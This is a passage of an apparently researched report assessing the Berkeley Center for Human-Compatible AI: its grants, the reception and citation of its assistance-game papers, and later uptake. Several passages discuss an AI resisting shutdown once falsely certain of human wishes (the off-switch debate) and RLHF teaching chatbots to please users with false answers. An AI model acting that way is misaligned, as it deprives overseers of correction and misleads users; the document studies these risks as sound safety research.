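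The claim about respectability is harder to establish than the claim about people. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe." Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their attitude to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic." Krueger has no obvious reason to play down CHAI's influence, since the center's 2023 report lists him as an affiliate.

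If attitudes changed only recently, ChatGPT may have done more to change them than seven years of conference papers. But Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, names Russell among a handful of established academics who brought alignment to mainstream researchers' attention. Both could be true if CHAI prepared a small group of professors to take on students once demand arrived, but did not cause much of that demand.

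### The laboratories did it themselves

AI companies now routinely train models on human preferences, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's comparisons of a model's answers. Some might count this as a victory for CHAI, because the model learns what people want without anyone having to write it all down. On the laboratory account, the companies deserve most of the credit. They needed products that followed instructions, and they had the staff and computers to make the method work.

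The best argument for this view is that companies have resources that universities lack. According to Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. Gleave, who trained at CHAI, said that academic computer science "is not structured to support that." Russell expected the field to accept a new approach only after seeing it work at scale. If he was right, a company has to run the decisive tests. Companies had also built their own safety teams. Thomas and Eli counted about 30 alignment researchers at OpenAI in 2022, whose approach included RLHF, and guessed that CHAI had the equivalent of about 20 full-time staff.

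Even if CHAI chose its conferences well, conferences may also have become a less important way to spread ideas. Gleave told Transformer that people have usually seen the big machine learning papers on Twitter before the conference. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields.

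No one clearly holds this account in its full form either. Transformer says that companies and nonprofits increasingly do the work of making AI safe, but also points out that academics formalized reinforcement learning and other basic methods. Some people who trained at CHAI hold a milder version. They think today's chatbots look a good deal like the assistants the theory described, but that the CIRL papers probably had little to do with the resemblance.

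The words "on their own" are accurate only if the companies' researchers would have reached much the same methods without CHAI's papers, its former students or the earlier academic work that both groups had read. Proof that companies did the scaling is not enough, because a company can develop a method at great expense and still owe the idea to a university.

### The theory was the obstacle

This account has a well-known advocate in Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and argues that assistance games won't make a powerful AI safe. The blogger Scott Alexander explained Yudkowsky's case and published Russell's replies in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022).

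Yudkowsky's two main objections are that nobody knows how to give a system trained by deep learning the kind of uncertainty the theory requires, and that a machine with that uncertainty might still resist shutdown once it expected to learn nothing more from people. Russell answered that the first objection applies only to deep learning, which future systems may combine with more programmable methods, and that the second assumes a machine that ruled out people's real wishes from the start. Alexander took neither side. He thought the dispute depended on whether an AI could end up with a model of human wishes that was wrong and could not be corrected.

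CHAI had already conceded part of this. In 2020, Russell called the off-switch game a partial solution, because a machine that starts with badly wrong assumptions may become falsely certain of what people want and then resist being switched off. Both sides agree the problem can arise but disagree about how likely it is and how much it damages the approach.

Of the two objections, the practical one explains much better why the idea didn't spread. If deep learning has no obvious place for a probability distribution over everything a user might want, most researchers will pick an easier method. The other objection concerns whether a machine far more capable than people would accept shutdown. That matters a great deal for safety, but an engineer choosing a training method this year may never consider it. Useful methods often spread despite their flaws. RLHF did, even though, as Russell complains,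 it can teach chatbots to please people with false answers.

Thomas and Eli leaned toward this practical objection. Thomas wrote that the hard part is getting a deep learning system to try to maximize a person's reward at all, and that CIRL doesn't solve this. Some of CHAI's own students and graduates have had similar doubts, which are hard to attribute to poor publicity because these people knew the theory well. A system that played assistance games well on large, realistic tasks would be strong evidence against this account.

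### Where the accounts part

| Account | Money | Papers | Graduates | Systems in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The route worked | The grants paid for work that would not otherwise have happened, and other funders followed | Researchers outside CHAI extend the assistance game | Many teach it or build on it | Some products act on their uncertainty about what users want |
| People and respectability spread, but not the method | The grants launched careers more than they advanced one framework | Good conferences accept the papers, but few outsiders build on them | They get good jobs in AI safety and mostly work on other topics | Little or no reward uncertainty |
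| The laboratories did it themselves | Company budgets mattered far more than the grants | The influential papers on learning preferences owe little to CHAI | Companies hire them, but for methods that the companies already had | Preference learning is common, in a form that companies developed |
| The theory was the obstacle | More money would not have helped much | Results on small problems rarely carry over to large ones | Those who know the theory well often leave it for technical reasons | Little or no reward uncertainty, whoever builds the system |

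The last column separates the accounts less than one might hope. If no chatbot acts on uncertainty about its user's wishes, that counts against the claim that the route worked for assistance games, but it fits all three of the other accounts. Most of the disagreement therefore comes down to causes, and to a few narrower questions:

- Does success mean making AI safety a normal subject or making the assistance game a normal method? No evidence can settle this.
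- How much of the work that followed the CIRL paper would have happened without the grants?
- Have people outside CHAI's circle used the theory in their own work, or have they mostly cited it in passing?
- When graduates moved on to other topics, was it because their new employers had different problems, or because they had come to think that assistance games wouldn't work?
- Did the companies' methods descend from CHAI's work, or did both grow out of earlier research on learning rewards from people?
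- Did academics start to take AI safety seriously before ChatGPT, when CHAI was one of the few university centers working on it, or only afterwards?
- Are the difficulties with assistance games permanent, or do they come from the way people currently train AI? If better techniques could remove them, the theory may have been early, and its slow spread by 2026 would say less about whether the academic route can work.

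## What the grants paid for and what would have happened without them

Open Philanthropy published the amount and purpose of each of its grants to CHAI. The grants' effects are harder to establish because we can't observe what would have happened without the 2016 launch grant. However, the dates rule out some possible effects, and Open Philanthropy recorded at the time what it thought Russell would do without its money.

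### Where the money went

Three grants went directly to the university. At least five more went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that hires people and buys equipment for university research groups.

| Date | Amount | Paid to | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | UC Berkeley | Launching the center |
| July 2017 | $403,890 | BERI | Contractors and part-time staff for CHAI, and BERI's core staff |
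| January 2019 | $250,000 | BERI | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | $200,000 over two years | UC Berkeley | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
| November 2019 | $705,000 over two years | BERI | One year of machine learning researchers and two years of support for CHAI |
| January 2021 | $11,955,246 over five years | UC Berkeley | More research and student training |
| February 2022 | $1,126,160 | BERI | A computing cluster and a part-time administrator |
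| After February 2022 | $1,050,000 over two years | BERI | Stipends, software and computing for interns |

The direct grants come to about $17.7 million and the BERI grants to about $3.5 million, a sixth of the total. Not all of the BERI money reached CHAI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*, part of the 2017 grant supported BERI's core staff, who might later serve other clients too.

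Open Philanthropy later revised two of these amounts. It updated the 2021 renewal in April 2024. The total reported on the EA Forum in June 2022, just over $17.1 million, leaves about $11.4 million for the renewal, so the update probably added $500,000 to $600,000. Open Philanthropy first listed the internship grant at $500,000. The listed amount had more than doubled by May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*, a copy of the funder's later record.

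The launch grant averaged about $1.1 million a year. According to Open Philanthropy, Russell had estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The renewal, which Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates to January 2021, raised the average to about $2.4 million a year. That is still only about a third of the $7 million, so CHAI's record tests the academic route on a fairly modest scale.

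Most of the direct money went to research and training. In the 2020–21 academic year, CHAI funded and trained 25 to 30 doctoral students and had a staff of five, according to Founders Pledge. It usually took about seven interns a year. The annual workshop was cheap by comparison, at roughly $1,000 per guest, or about $85,000 for the 85 people who came in 2019.

CHAI probably didn't pay the full cost of its students. It spent about $1.65 million in 2020. Divided among 25 students, that would be $66,000 each, with nothing left for staff, interns or events. Fellowships, teaching jobs and professors' other grants probably made up the difference. The center may therefore have only partly funded the doctorates of "CHAI students", in which case its grants deserve only part of the credit for what graduates did later.

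The BERI grants paid for things that are hard to buy through a university. Open Philanthropy had the impression that academic institutions often struggle to spend money flexibly. BERI first helped with CHAI's website and events. By early 2019, after talking to professors and students, Open Philanthropy had concluded that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support.

The stated term of that support was fairly short. According to Open Philanthropy, the second grant for technical staff paid for machine learning researchers for only one year. The next large BERI grant went mainly on a computing cluster, which Good Ventures describes as being for CHAI's own use. The cluster would have helped with work on simulated assistants and small neural networks, but the whole grant was around one percent or less of what a company spent on computing to train a leading model in 2025.

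After 2016, the funder's descriptions mention people, training and equipment but not particular research topics, so they don't show how much money went to assistance games. Three of CHAI's 21 current graduate students name the subject in their profiles, and applying that share to the combined $21.2 million gives a very crude guess of about $3 million. The true figure could easily be half or twice that, because profiles from 2026 are a poor guide to spending in 2018 and many students work on several things at once.

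### Money after January 2026

The renewal was originally scheduled to end in about January 2026. Open Philanthropy's list of grants to UC Berkeley, as of November 2025, includes nothing for CHAI after the 2021 grant. It is unclear whether the funder, by then called Coefficient Giving, renewed its support in 2026.

CHAI's survival doesn't settle the question either. The center spent about $1.25 million in 2021, well below plan because of the pandemic, and had about $11 million in cash and pledges. It planned to spend around $1.75 million in 2022. At that rate the money would have lasted about six years, into 2028. Spending probably grew after 2022, but CHAI could have reached the end of 2026 without a new grant.

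Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy kept funding AI safety at Berkeley through other grants. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* records a $775,000 gift in February 2025 to Dragan's laboratory, which studies how AI agents can work with, around and in support of people. That work is close to assistance games, and Dragan is one of CHAI's original professors, but the gift went to the laboratory rather than the center. The November 2025 list also includes $2,587,634 for computing for AI safety research and $739,866 for a software engineering benchmark. Some of the computing may serve CHAI's students, but neither grant bears the center's name.

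Other donors have given much less, and small donations added very little. In *Spring Donations* (2021), CHAI thanks Founders Pledge for $2,330 and other online donors for a total of $17,746. Together, these donations equal about three days of funding from the renewal at its average rate.

Even these donors' support depended partly on Open Philanthropy's. Founders Pledge had relied on Open Philanthropy's staff, and Giving What We Can's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI)* cites Founders Pledge's evaluation as the reason for the organization's earlier recommendation. It also counts CHAI's research output and Open Philanthropy's funding as signs of cost-effectiveness. A donor who consulted all three would have found endorsements that all drew on Open Philanthropy's judgment. Without the launch grant, much of this smaller support might never have arrived.

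Attention has since moved elsewhere. The four groups in Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* include FAR AI, which a CHAI graduate founded, but not CHAI. Founders Pledge was still evaluating other organizations, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean it thought CHAI's work had got worse.

### The idea came before the money

The CIRL paper went online on June 9, 2016, eleven weeks before the date of CHAI's launch notice and too early for the grant to have paid for it. Yet Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thank CHAI in the paper's acknowledgements. They presumably added this when revising the paper for publication, after the center existed. They also thank these sources:

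- a program on scientific discovery at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency
- Berkeley Deep Drive, a university center for research on automated driving
- the Future of Life Institute
- a defense contract, numbered N66001-15-2-4048
- the National Science Foundation, for Hadfield-Menell's graduate fellowship

The "15" in the contract number stands for fiscal year 2015, so at least some of this money was in place well before the center. Some of the funding was AI safety philanthropy, through the Future of Life Institute, but much of the list is ordinary research funding. Evidently, a robotics group could use money meant for science, defense and cars to work on machines that infer people's goals. This weakens any claim that the idea needed a special center to exist.

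The prospect of a grant may have encouraged the paper. Open Philanthropy had talked with Russell several times about funding his work, and they began discussing a center more concretely earlier in 2016, so Russell may well have expected money by June. But an expected grant could not yet pay a student's stipend, and Hadfield-Menell was already well into a doctorate.

The timing argument also applies to two later papers with Hadfield-Menell as first author, the off-switch paper from later in 2016 and "Inverse Reward Design" from 2017. American doctoral programs usually choose students in the winter for the following autumn, so the first class that CHAI could recruit with the grant would have started in autumn 2017. The grant may have freed up time for the 2017 paper or paid for some of the work, but it did not bring Hadfield-Menell to Berkeley. The center's recruiting therefore contributed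 little to the theory's three best-known early papers.

The grants look more important to *AssistanceZero* than to the original theory of assistance games. This 2025 paper tried to make assistance games work at a larger scale, using a building game with an enormous number of possible goals. Its first author, Cassidy Laidlaw, became a CHAI student after the center opened, and the project needed the kind of engineering and computing that the BERI grants supported.

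### A forecast for 2018

Open Philanthropy gave a 50 percent chance that two things would both be true two years after the launch grant: the center would be spending at least $2 million a year, and at least one of the funder's relevant technical advisors would consider the center's reputation in the field reasonably good.

The part of the forecast about reputation probably came true. According to Founders Pledge, Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy saw some evidence in 2017 that CHAI was helping the technical field of AI safety grow. Dewey had investigated several of the CHAI grants, so he was partly judging his own work. Still, the forecast depended on only one advisor's opinion, and the threshold was "reasonably good."

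The center probably did not spend $2 million in 2018. The launch grant supplied about $1.1 million a year on average, and the 2017 BERI grant could have added at most $0.4 million in 2018. The remaining $0.5 million would have had to come from Russell's other known funding, which seems unlikely given how much of it he had already committed. Even in 2020, the center spent only about $1.65 million. The 2018 total could reach $2 million under a broader definition of the center that includes its professors' own grants.

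If this reading is right, the forecast as a whole failed. A single miss at 50 percent is almost no evidence about the funder's judgment. But CHAI seems to have earned a good reputation on a smaller budget than the one in the forecast.

### Berkeley without the launch grant

The best evidence that the grant mattered is Open Philanthropy's understanding that Russell would not announce such a center without substantial new money. Russell's other sources were modest:

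- about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute
- about $280,000 from DARPA
- about $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, spread over ten years

If the Leverhulme money arrived evenly, the three sources provided about $1.4 million during the five years of the launch grant, a quarter of what Open Philanthropy gave. Russell had already committed most of the $1.4 million or soon would. Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to give the center substantial support in the near future.

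The figures support the claim that the center would not have happened without Open Philanthropy's money. About $280,000 a year, much of it committed, could help a professor and a few students but couldn't pay for a center that needed at least $1.5 million in its first year. Still, an applicant has a reason to tell a funder that nothing will happen without its money, and the funder has a reason to believe it. Berkeley staff also reviewed Open Philanthropy's account before publication.

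Russell's one serious alternative was a National Science Foundation Expedition grant he had applied for, worth roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. At $700,000 to $1 million a year, it would have come close to replacing the launch grant. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait, because competition for these grants was fierce and it expected no decision until at least a few months after January 2017. The application probably failed. In 2023, Russell described the center as supported by gifts from independent donors, which would be an odd description if it had a ten-year government grant.

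A center in 2016 was therefore very unlikely without Open Philanthropy, but the research would have continued. Russell and the seven other professors in the launch proposal already had jobs, laboratories and students. Abbeel and Dragan would have kept working on robots that learn from people, and Russell would have kept arguing that machines should be unsure of their objectives. Hadfield-Menell would very likely have finished the doctorate. Some papers on assistance games would still have appeared, but probably fewer, and with less emphasis on extreme risks.

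The more realistic alternative to a center in 2016 may be one that opened later. Other donors interested in AI safety were giving to CHAI by the early 2020s, and ChatGPT brought the subject far more attention from late 2022. A doctorate at Berkeley might take five to seven years, so students who entered in autumn 2017 would finish between 2022 and 2024, just as interest was rising. If a similar center had opened in 2020 and its first class had entered in 2021, those students would finish between 2026 and 2028. On this view, the launch grant started the center roughly four years earlier, when few universities had anything comparable.

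The case for the 2021 renewal is different because CHAI by then had a reputation, a staff and a record to show other funders. But those funders had given so little that CHAI would probably have had to shrink once the first grant ran out. The renewal protected student places for several years, which matters to a professor deciding whether to admit a student for that long.

### What the money can explain

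The grants by far best explain why the center lasted. No other known source was large enough, and Open Philanthropy's second commitment began before the first was due to end. The grants also explain BERI's engineers, the cluster and the later internships more directly than they explain almost anything else at CHAI, because the funder paid specifically for them. The professors might have found some engineers elsewhere, but professors and students were asking for more help in 2019, three years after the center opened.

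The grants affected student places, but less than the total of 25 to 30 students suggests, because some of those students would have come to Berkeley anyway and worked on robotics, game theory or another part of machine learning. For them, the grants probably changed the topic of a doctorate or the people they talked to. For those who applied because of CHAI, the grants may have determined whether they entered AI safety. Only someone with the admissions records and the students' own accounts could tell how many were in each group.

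This does not make the grants responsible for the founding idea, but they may have sustained work on it long enough for a new group of students to try it with better tools. If assistance games made slow progress after 2021, a lack of money at CHAI probably wasn't the reason, since the center ended that year with enough money for several years of spending.

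## How the papers were received and who built on them

The grants let CHAI keep working on assistance games, but whether anyone else took up the idea depended largely on the papers. Selective conferences accepted them from the start. A few researchers in robotics and interface design have adapted the theory to their own problems, and the field's standard textbook covers it. But researchers outside CHAI have rarely built on the full model, and CHAI's own reports list very little work on it after 2020.

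### What the first reviewers thought

The NIPS conference sent the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to four anonymous reviewers and later published their comments. Two called the model novel. A third liked it as a general framework that covers both inverse reinforcement learning and the question of how best to teach a machine. The fourth found the problem interesting but doubted the paper's novelty and technical quality.

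The theorems impressed the reviewers less than the model did. One reviewer thought the results "quite straightforward" and some of the proofs "a bit hand wavy." Another did not find the theory particularly deep and thought the paper's value depended mainly on how realistic and important the model was. The most critical reviewer thought the proof of the first theorem, which turns the game into a POMDP, was either wrong or unclear, and another proof was mathematically unsound.

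The objection to the first proof seems to concern the explanation rather than the theorem. In the proof, the robot simulates the imaginary coordinator, which the reviewer thought contradicted the coordinator's definition, because the coordinator chooses a rule for the human as well as an action for the robot. But the coordinator doesn't know θ and sees nothing that the robot can't see, so the robot can work out both the rule and the action, take the action, and leave the human to apply the rule. Robotics researchers were still citing the result in 2026.

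Two reviewers wanted a stronger link to the real world. One wrote that only a real experiment would show that the model works in practice. Another complained that the first example came on page 6, asked which real situations the model was meant to describe, and wasn't sure what the human and the robot were doing in the grid experiment. The conference accepted the paper without a real experiment, and the published version used only simulated humans.

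The reviewers also questioned some of the assumptions. One found it strange that the human and the robot both know the prior over θ, and suggested treating it as the robot's starting belief. That seemingly small change would affect the theory. In the paperclip example, a human who slightly prefers staples makes one of each because she can predict what the robot will conclude. She can't predict that without knowing what the robot believes at the start. Real users seldom know what an assistant assumes about them, so assuming a shared prior is a practical weakness as well as a technical one.

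Another reviewer asked whether the paperclip example works only because the human and the robot have different options, and it does. If the human could also make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, an expert would make 90 staples when θ is below 4/9, 50 of each when it is between 4/9 and 5/9, and 90 paperclips when it is higher. The robot would do best by copying her, so she would have no reason to do anything else. But in the grid experiment both players steer the same simulated robot, and teaching still greatly reduced the robot's regret, so the general claim that expert demonstrations can be poor lessons doesn't depend on the difference in options.

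A reviewer also wondered whether expert demonstrations did so badly on the grid because the robot saw only one. Demonstrations from several starting squares might have shown the robot more of the grid and narrowed the gap between the two methods.

None of the published reviews of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned the danger of losing control of advanced AI. The closest was a request to explain the King Midas analogy, since some readers might not know it. The conference's subject keywords for the paper were ranking and preference learning, game theory and econometrics, and active learning. The abstract opens with machines that should be helpful and "pose no unwarranted risks," so the reviewers had seen the motive, but they seem to have judged the work as an ordinary paper on learning from demonstrations.

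CHAI hoped that accepted papers would make AI safety respectable. The acceptance is good evidence that reviewers in 2016 could see the assistance game as normal machine learning. It is much weaker evidence that they had come to respect AI safety as a subject, because they could approve of the model without caring about the risks. It also doesn't show that they expected the model to work outside a simulation. The published reviews include no scores, so they don't show whether the paper was accepted easily or narrowly.

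### What CHAI published and where

The conferences kept accepting papers on assistance games. In the 2020 progress report, Russell featured 20 papers from the center's first four years and described 13 of them as work on assistance games or their special cases. His 2022 report adds one more, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. The table counts these 14 papers by conference year.

| Year | NeurIPS | ICML | IJCAI | Robotics conferences | Workshops | Total |
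|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2017 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2018 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2019 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2020 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 14 |

None of the 14 papers appeared at ICLR, although CHAI published other work there, including a paper on fooling systems trained by reinforcement learning. Two of the three robotics papers won prizes. *LESS is More*, on predicting human behavior, won best technical paper at the 2020 HRI conference, and a paper on teaching robots took second place for "Blue Sky Ideas" at a 2017 robotics symposium.

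This is a generous count, since four of the papers, including *LESS is More*, are mainly about how to model real people. Russell called them first forays into assistance games with actual humans, but they could be useful to someone with no interest in assistance games. Without these four, the total falls to ten, and two of those are about inverse reward design, which is also a borderline case.

It is harder to say how much of CHAI's work these 13 papers represent. They make up about two thirds of the papers Russell featured in a 2020 report, but only 7 percent of the roughly 180 publications in its appendix. The appendix includes many psychology papers by Griffiths and work by the Cornell and Michigan groups on subjects ranging from the logic of causation to fraud in financial markets. Judging by their titles, another two dozen or so papers are on topics closely related to assistance games,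 such as inferring rewards or learning from a person's corrections. Including them raises the share of the appendix to about a fifth.

The later reports contain much less work on the assistance game. CHAI researchers published 54 papers from July 2020 to December 2021, but only *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* was plainly about the game itself. It won a Best Paper award at a NeurIPS workshop but did not appear at the main conference. It was probably the unpublished paper on "assistance POMDPs" that Russell mentioned in 2020, when it was still under review. Russell presented assistance POMDPs as one of two restricted forms of the assistance game that together cover many existing methods for learning preferences. The paper on the other form, *Reward-Rational (Implicit) Choice*, appeared at the main NeurIPS conference in 2020 and is counted there in the table.

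In its report for 2020 and 2021, CHAI also claims credit for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, which introduced a set of exam questions that became one of the standard tests for language models. The test probably reached far more machine learning researchers than anything CHAI published on assistance games. It is a success for some of the people around the center, but it is unrelated to the idea of a machine that is unsure what its user wants.

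In the report for May 2022 to April 2023, Russell named assistance games first among the center's themes, but none of the listed papers has the term in its title. He also described the theme more loosely than before, as how AI systems can best learn from human instruction, "especially imperfect human instructions." Many papers on learning from feedback would fit that description even if their models had no hidden reward parameter or human who adapts to the machine. Even if three of the 32 papers by student researchers used the original model without naming it, they would make up under 10 percent. The report gave much more attention to the Go paper, which ICML accepted that year.

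No comparable list covers the years since then. CHAI's news page has twelve undated items, apparently from 2024 and 2025, and none has assistance games in its title. The page is incomplete, since it leaves out *AssistanceZero*. Two items announce the same paper, on whether an AI agent can avoid pursuing the wrong goal by asking for help when it is uncertain. Another describes a benchmark for learning when to act alone and when to hand control to an expert. Both projects share the assistance game's basic idea that an unsure machine should ask. But neither needs the game's mathematics, because a machine can learn when to ask for help without keeping a probability for each thing its user might want.

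CHAI began publishing less on assistance games before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The boom in language models may have discouraged a return to the topic, but it can't explain why CHAI published so little on it in 2020 and 2021. The drop may look sharper than it was, because identifying papers by title misses some relevant work and a small center's output varies a lot from year to year.

### Citations

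The citation figures in CHAI's 2020 report show roughly how far the idea had spread after four years, though they can't settle whether later work extended it. Russell, linking to the scholarly search engine Semantic Scholar, reported that Hadfield-Menell's 33 publications had 519 citations in total in September 2020. CIRL had fewer than 519, since the total also covers the off-switch paper, "Inverse Reward Design" and about 30 others.

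Dorsa Sadigh and Jaime Fernández Fisac, two other Berkeley graduates featured in the report, make a fair comparison because both work on robots that interact with people. Sadigh had 1,201 citations for 62 publications and Fernández Fisac had 697 for 36, which is about 19 citations per publication for each of them. Hadfield-Menell averaged about 16. The comparison is imperfect because Sadigh finished a doctorate three years earlier and the three share some co-authors. Still, these figures don't suggest that the assistance game had become unusually influential by 2020.

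Semantic Scholar also marks a citation as highly influential when its software classifies the cited work as very important to the new paper. It marked 27 of Hadfield-Menell's 519 citations this way, about one in twenty, and the proportions for Sadigh and Fisac were similar. If the same rate held for CIRL alone, 500 citations would include only about 25 papers that relied on it heavily. The software can misclassify individual papers, and the totals are surely much higher now, but the low rate is a good reason to look at what later authors did with the theory.

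### A robot coach

Robotics researchers know the assistance game and have questioned its use. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) call it widely studied but explain why it doesn't suit their goal of building an AI coach that helps people learn to fly racing drones. An assistant that keeps correcting the pilot's mistakes will produce good laps in the short term, but the pilot may never learn to fly without it.

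Their "coaching game" keeps much of CIRL's structure, including the hidden parameter θ and the machine's belief about it. However, θ now stands for the learner's skill rather than what the learner wants, and the players no longer share a reward. The learner is rewarded for flying well with help, while the coach's reward is how well the learner would do from that moment on if the coach stopped helping.

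Wang and colleagues point out that an assistance game reduces to a POMDP and that researchers have recently found ways to solve larger ones. They can't use this reduction directly because their players have different rewards. Instead, they get a POMDP by simulating a learner who follows a fixed rule for each skill level and may improve after a success or a failure. The simulated learner never acts in order to inform the coach, so the training method also drops the idea of a human who teaches.

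They tested the coach with 33 people on a drone-racing simulator. After 40 minutes of training, lap times had fallen by 27.9 percent on average for people with the new coach, compared with 11.3 and 6.2 percent for people with two existing AI coaches. The 2016 reviewer had asked for this sort of test with real people, but it supports the coaching game, not the assistance game.

A defender of assistance games could argue that Wang and colleagues gave up the shared reward too quickly. If a pilot wants to become good at flying, future skill is part of what the pilot values, and a machine that served those wishes would also step back sometimes. This works in principle, but the machine would have to infer how much the pilot cares about future skill, even though the pilot may happily accept help in the moment. Specifying the coach's goal directly avoids that problem, but the designers then decide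 what is good for the learner, which Russell wanted machines to stop taking for granted.

The paper also shows why the extension test has to include authors' names. Its authors work at the University of Pennsylvania and Johns Hopkins, neither of which is a CHAI base. But one of the two senior authors, Haimin Hu, trained at Princeton under Fisac, who took Russell's 2016 course and co-wrote several of the early papers on assistance games. The idea changed as it spread, and it seems to have spread at least partly from person to person, as one would expect of an academic route.

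### Interfaces and a parallel line of work

The clearest use of the theory by people with no apparent tie to CHAI comes from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use software and devices. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, CHI 2026), presented at the field's main conference, proposed a common mathematical language for recommendation engines, adaptive menus and intelligent assistants. It models the user and the assistant as two agents who take turns working on a task, each with only partial information about the other.

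They chose two agents for much the same reason as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A model in which only the assistant makes decisions can't adapt to a user who behaves strategically, or recognize that she may be doing something only to teach the assistant. They also criticize an older approach in which software steps in whenever the immediate benefit seems greater than the immediate downside. An email assistant built that way has little reason to ask which messages are urgent, because the question takes the user's time now and helps only later.

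Gori and colleagues present CIRL as a special case of a broader model, the partially observable stochastic game, in which each agent can have its own observations and its own reward. Nobody can solve these games efficiently in general, so every usable method adds restrictions. CIRL requires that both players share the human's reward and that only the reward parameter θ is hidden. Gori and colleagues treat these restrictions mainly as a way to make the problem solvable, whereas Russell considers the shared reward essential because it makes the machine work for the person. The broader model would also let a designer reward a recommendation engine for clicks.

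These researchers build on CIRL, but they no longer give it special status and they drop most of its safety purpose. They offer designers a software library and worked examples, but no guarantee that a machine will accept correction. They write that robotics and machine learning borrow a lot from each other's work on assistance, while human-computer interaction "remains less integrated." Their proposal of a common language in 2026 suggests that the assistance game had not already become one for interface designers.

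CHAI's reports don't list any of the four as affiliates or students. Gori works at Sorbonne University, and in 2022 Russell listed a computer scientist there, Vincent Corruble, as a new CHAI affiliate. Being at the same large university is a very weak connection, so the paper still counts as use outside CHAI.

Other researchers have worked on nearly the same problem under a different name. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Games*, Kleine Buening, George and Dimitrakakis (2021) study an agent that cooperates with a partner without access to their joint reward. The partner responds as well as it can to the agent's policy but may play imperfectly. The agent must learn the reward quickly while keeping the pair's behavior close to optimal.

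That setup has all three marks of an assistance game. The agent also commits to a policy first and can choose one that makes the partner's response informative. CIRL emphasizes the lessons the human gives, while Kleine Buening and colleagues ask how the machine can set up useful ones. Their title refers to inverse reinforcement learning, so a search for "assistance games" could easily miss the paper. CHAI should get credit only if they built on CIRL, and they may instead have started mainly from the older field that both share.

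The work also drew some early interest from outside CHAI. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* came out in 2017, and CHAI's appendix of about 180 publications doesn't include it. The small off-switch model probably spread more easily than the full assistance game because anyone who knows basic game theory can change one of its assumptions and work out what follows.

### How a field review lists the idea

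AI safety researchers still treat assistance games as a separate line of work. A 2025 review of the field has an entry called *Assistance games, assistive agents*, which describes the aim as formalizing how AI assistants learn about human preferences under uncertainty. The entry lists five people and five recent works.

All five people have ties to CHAI. Russell and Dragan helped found it, Krueger is an affiliate, and Caspar Oesterheld has written papers with Russell. The 2022 progress report lists the fifth, Joar Skalse, as a new collaborator. Russell or Dragan co-wrote four of the five works. After nine years, reviewers of the field could fill the entry almost entirely with people and works connected to CHAI.

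Only *AssistanceZero* and *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* have "assistance games" in their titles. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* are about empowerment. The remaining work, *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* by Madhava Gaikwad, has a title about alignment in general and is the only one without Russell or Dragan as an author.

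These five works and three from 2026 are a small sample of recent work that uses the theory. The three are the coaching paper, the interface paper and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's paper on corrigible assistance.

- Three build directly on the assistance game, and each has a CHAI professor or graduate among its authors.
- Two adapt it or fold it into something broader. One of these has a link to CHAI through Hu, and the interface paper has no apparent link.
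- Two pursue the same practical goal by another method, with Dragan as a co-author.
- One appears to be about a different subject.

In this sample of eight works, nobody outside CHAI's network has extended the assistance game as it stands. The sample is too small to estimate a proportion, and it probably understates outside use, because five of the works come from a list by people who follow AI safety and would know Berkeley's work best. A sample of robotics or game theory papers might include more like the one by Kleine Buening and colleagues.

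CHAI's emphasis on collaboration also makes the extension test harder to pass. CHAI's *Our Research* calls collaborations key to bringing the center's views into mainstream AI research. When a researcher elsewhere likes the idea, the natural next step is a joint paper, after which that person no longer counts as an outsider under the test. A fair assessment would give some credit for these collaborators. But a standard method should also appear regularly in papers by people who have never met its inventors, as reinforcement learning does, and assistance games rarely appear in such papers.

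### The books and the classroom

Russell also presented the idea to a general audience in *Human Compatible* (2019). Three winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, praised the book. Judea Pearl wrote that it had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns" about controlling superintelligent machines, and Andrew Yao said that Russell's proposed solution had opened a new direction in AI research. Publishers collect such comments to sell books, but Pearl's wording suggests that a scientist can accept Russell's concerns after reading one book without adopting his method, which would mean changing what they work on.

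According to Russell, the 2020 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* describes at length the risks of giving machines fixed objectives and the principles of an alternative approach, and includes most of the technical material from CHAI's featured papers. The chapter on simple decisions covers deference to humans, and the chapter on decisions with several agents covers assistance games. Students can therefore learn the basic theory from the same book that teaches them search and logic.

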